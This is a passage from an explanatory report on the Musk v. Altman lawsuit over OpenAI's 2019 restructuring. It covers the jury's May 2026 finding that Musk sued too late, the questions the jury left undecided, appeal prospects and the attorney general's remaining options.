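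The more strongly Musk attacked the 2019 partnership, the easier it was for OpenAI to argue that he should have sued by 2022. To keep his claims within the time limit, he had to treat the original capped-profit company as tolerable and argue that the breach came later. The best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure was therefore a poor test of whether the 2019 change was lawful.

Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide the timing question herself, because it depended on disputed facts. Her finding that Altman had not told Musk how high the cap was, or how much of the charity was moving, helped Musk. But OpenAI had published the 100-times cap on the day of the announcement, and had said that the new company employed most of its staff. Musk, who had donated $38 million, could have found both facts in a few minutes. Microsoft's own 20-times cap was secret, so he had a better excuse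 for not knowing about it. The tweet was probably the hardest evidence for him to explain, because he wrote it almost eleven months before the earliest cut-off.

### The verdict of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took about 90 minutes to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

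The verdict form had eight questions, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported before deliberations began. The jurors answered two of them, according to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. They found that the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment were both too late, and the form then told them to skip the rest. They did not decide:

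- whether Altman, Brockman or the nonprofit had breached a charitable trust, in 2019 or later;
- whether the defendants had enriched themselves unjustly;
- whether Microsoft had knowingly helped;
- whether Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants, or his own conduct should bar him from relief.

The jurors did not have to say what Musk knew or which event should have alerted him, and the nonprofit still existed. FindLaw therefore goes too far in writing that the jury concluded Musk knew before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it was "substantive". Savitt has a point, since the jurors had to weigh three weeks of evidence about what Musk knew and when. But a finding about Musk's knowledge does not show that OpenAI treated the charity fairly.

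Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings that the evidence supports. Subburam thinks Altman's reassurances give Musk a case, and notes that the judge had found genuine disputes of fact before the trial. That finding helped Musk get to a jury, but it is less useful now that the jury has resolved the dispute against him. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, not a ruling on the 2019 partnership.

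*Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that by 26 May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. Those claims concern competition, not the charity's assets.

The verdict does not bind the attorneys general. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so in principle Bonta or his successor could challenge the March 2019 transfer until 2029. Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI makes that unlikely. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit.
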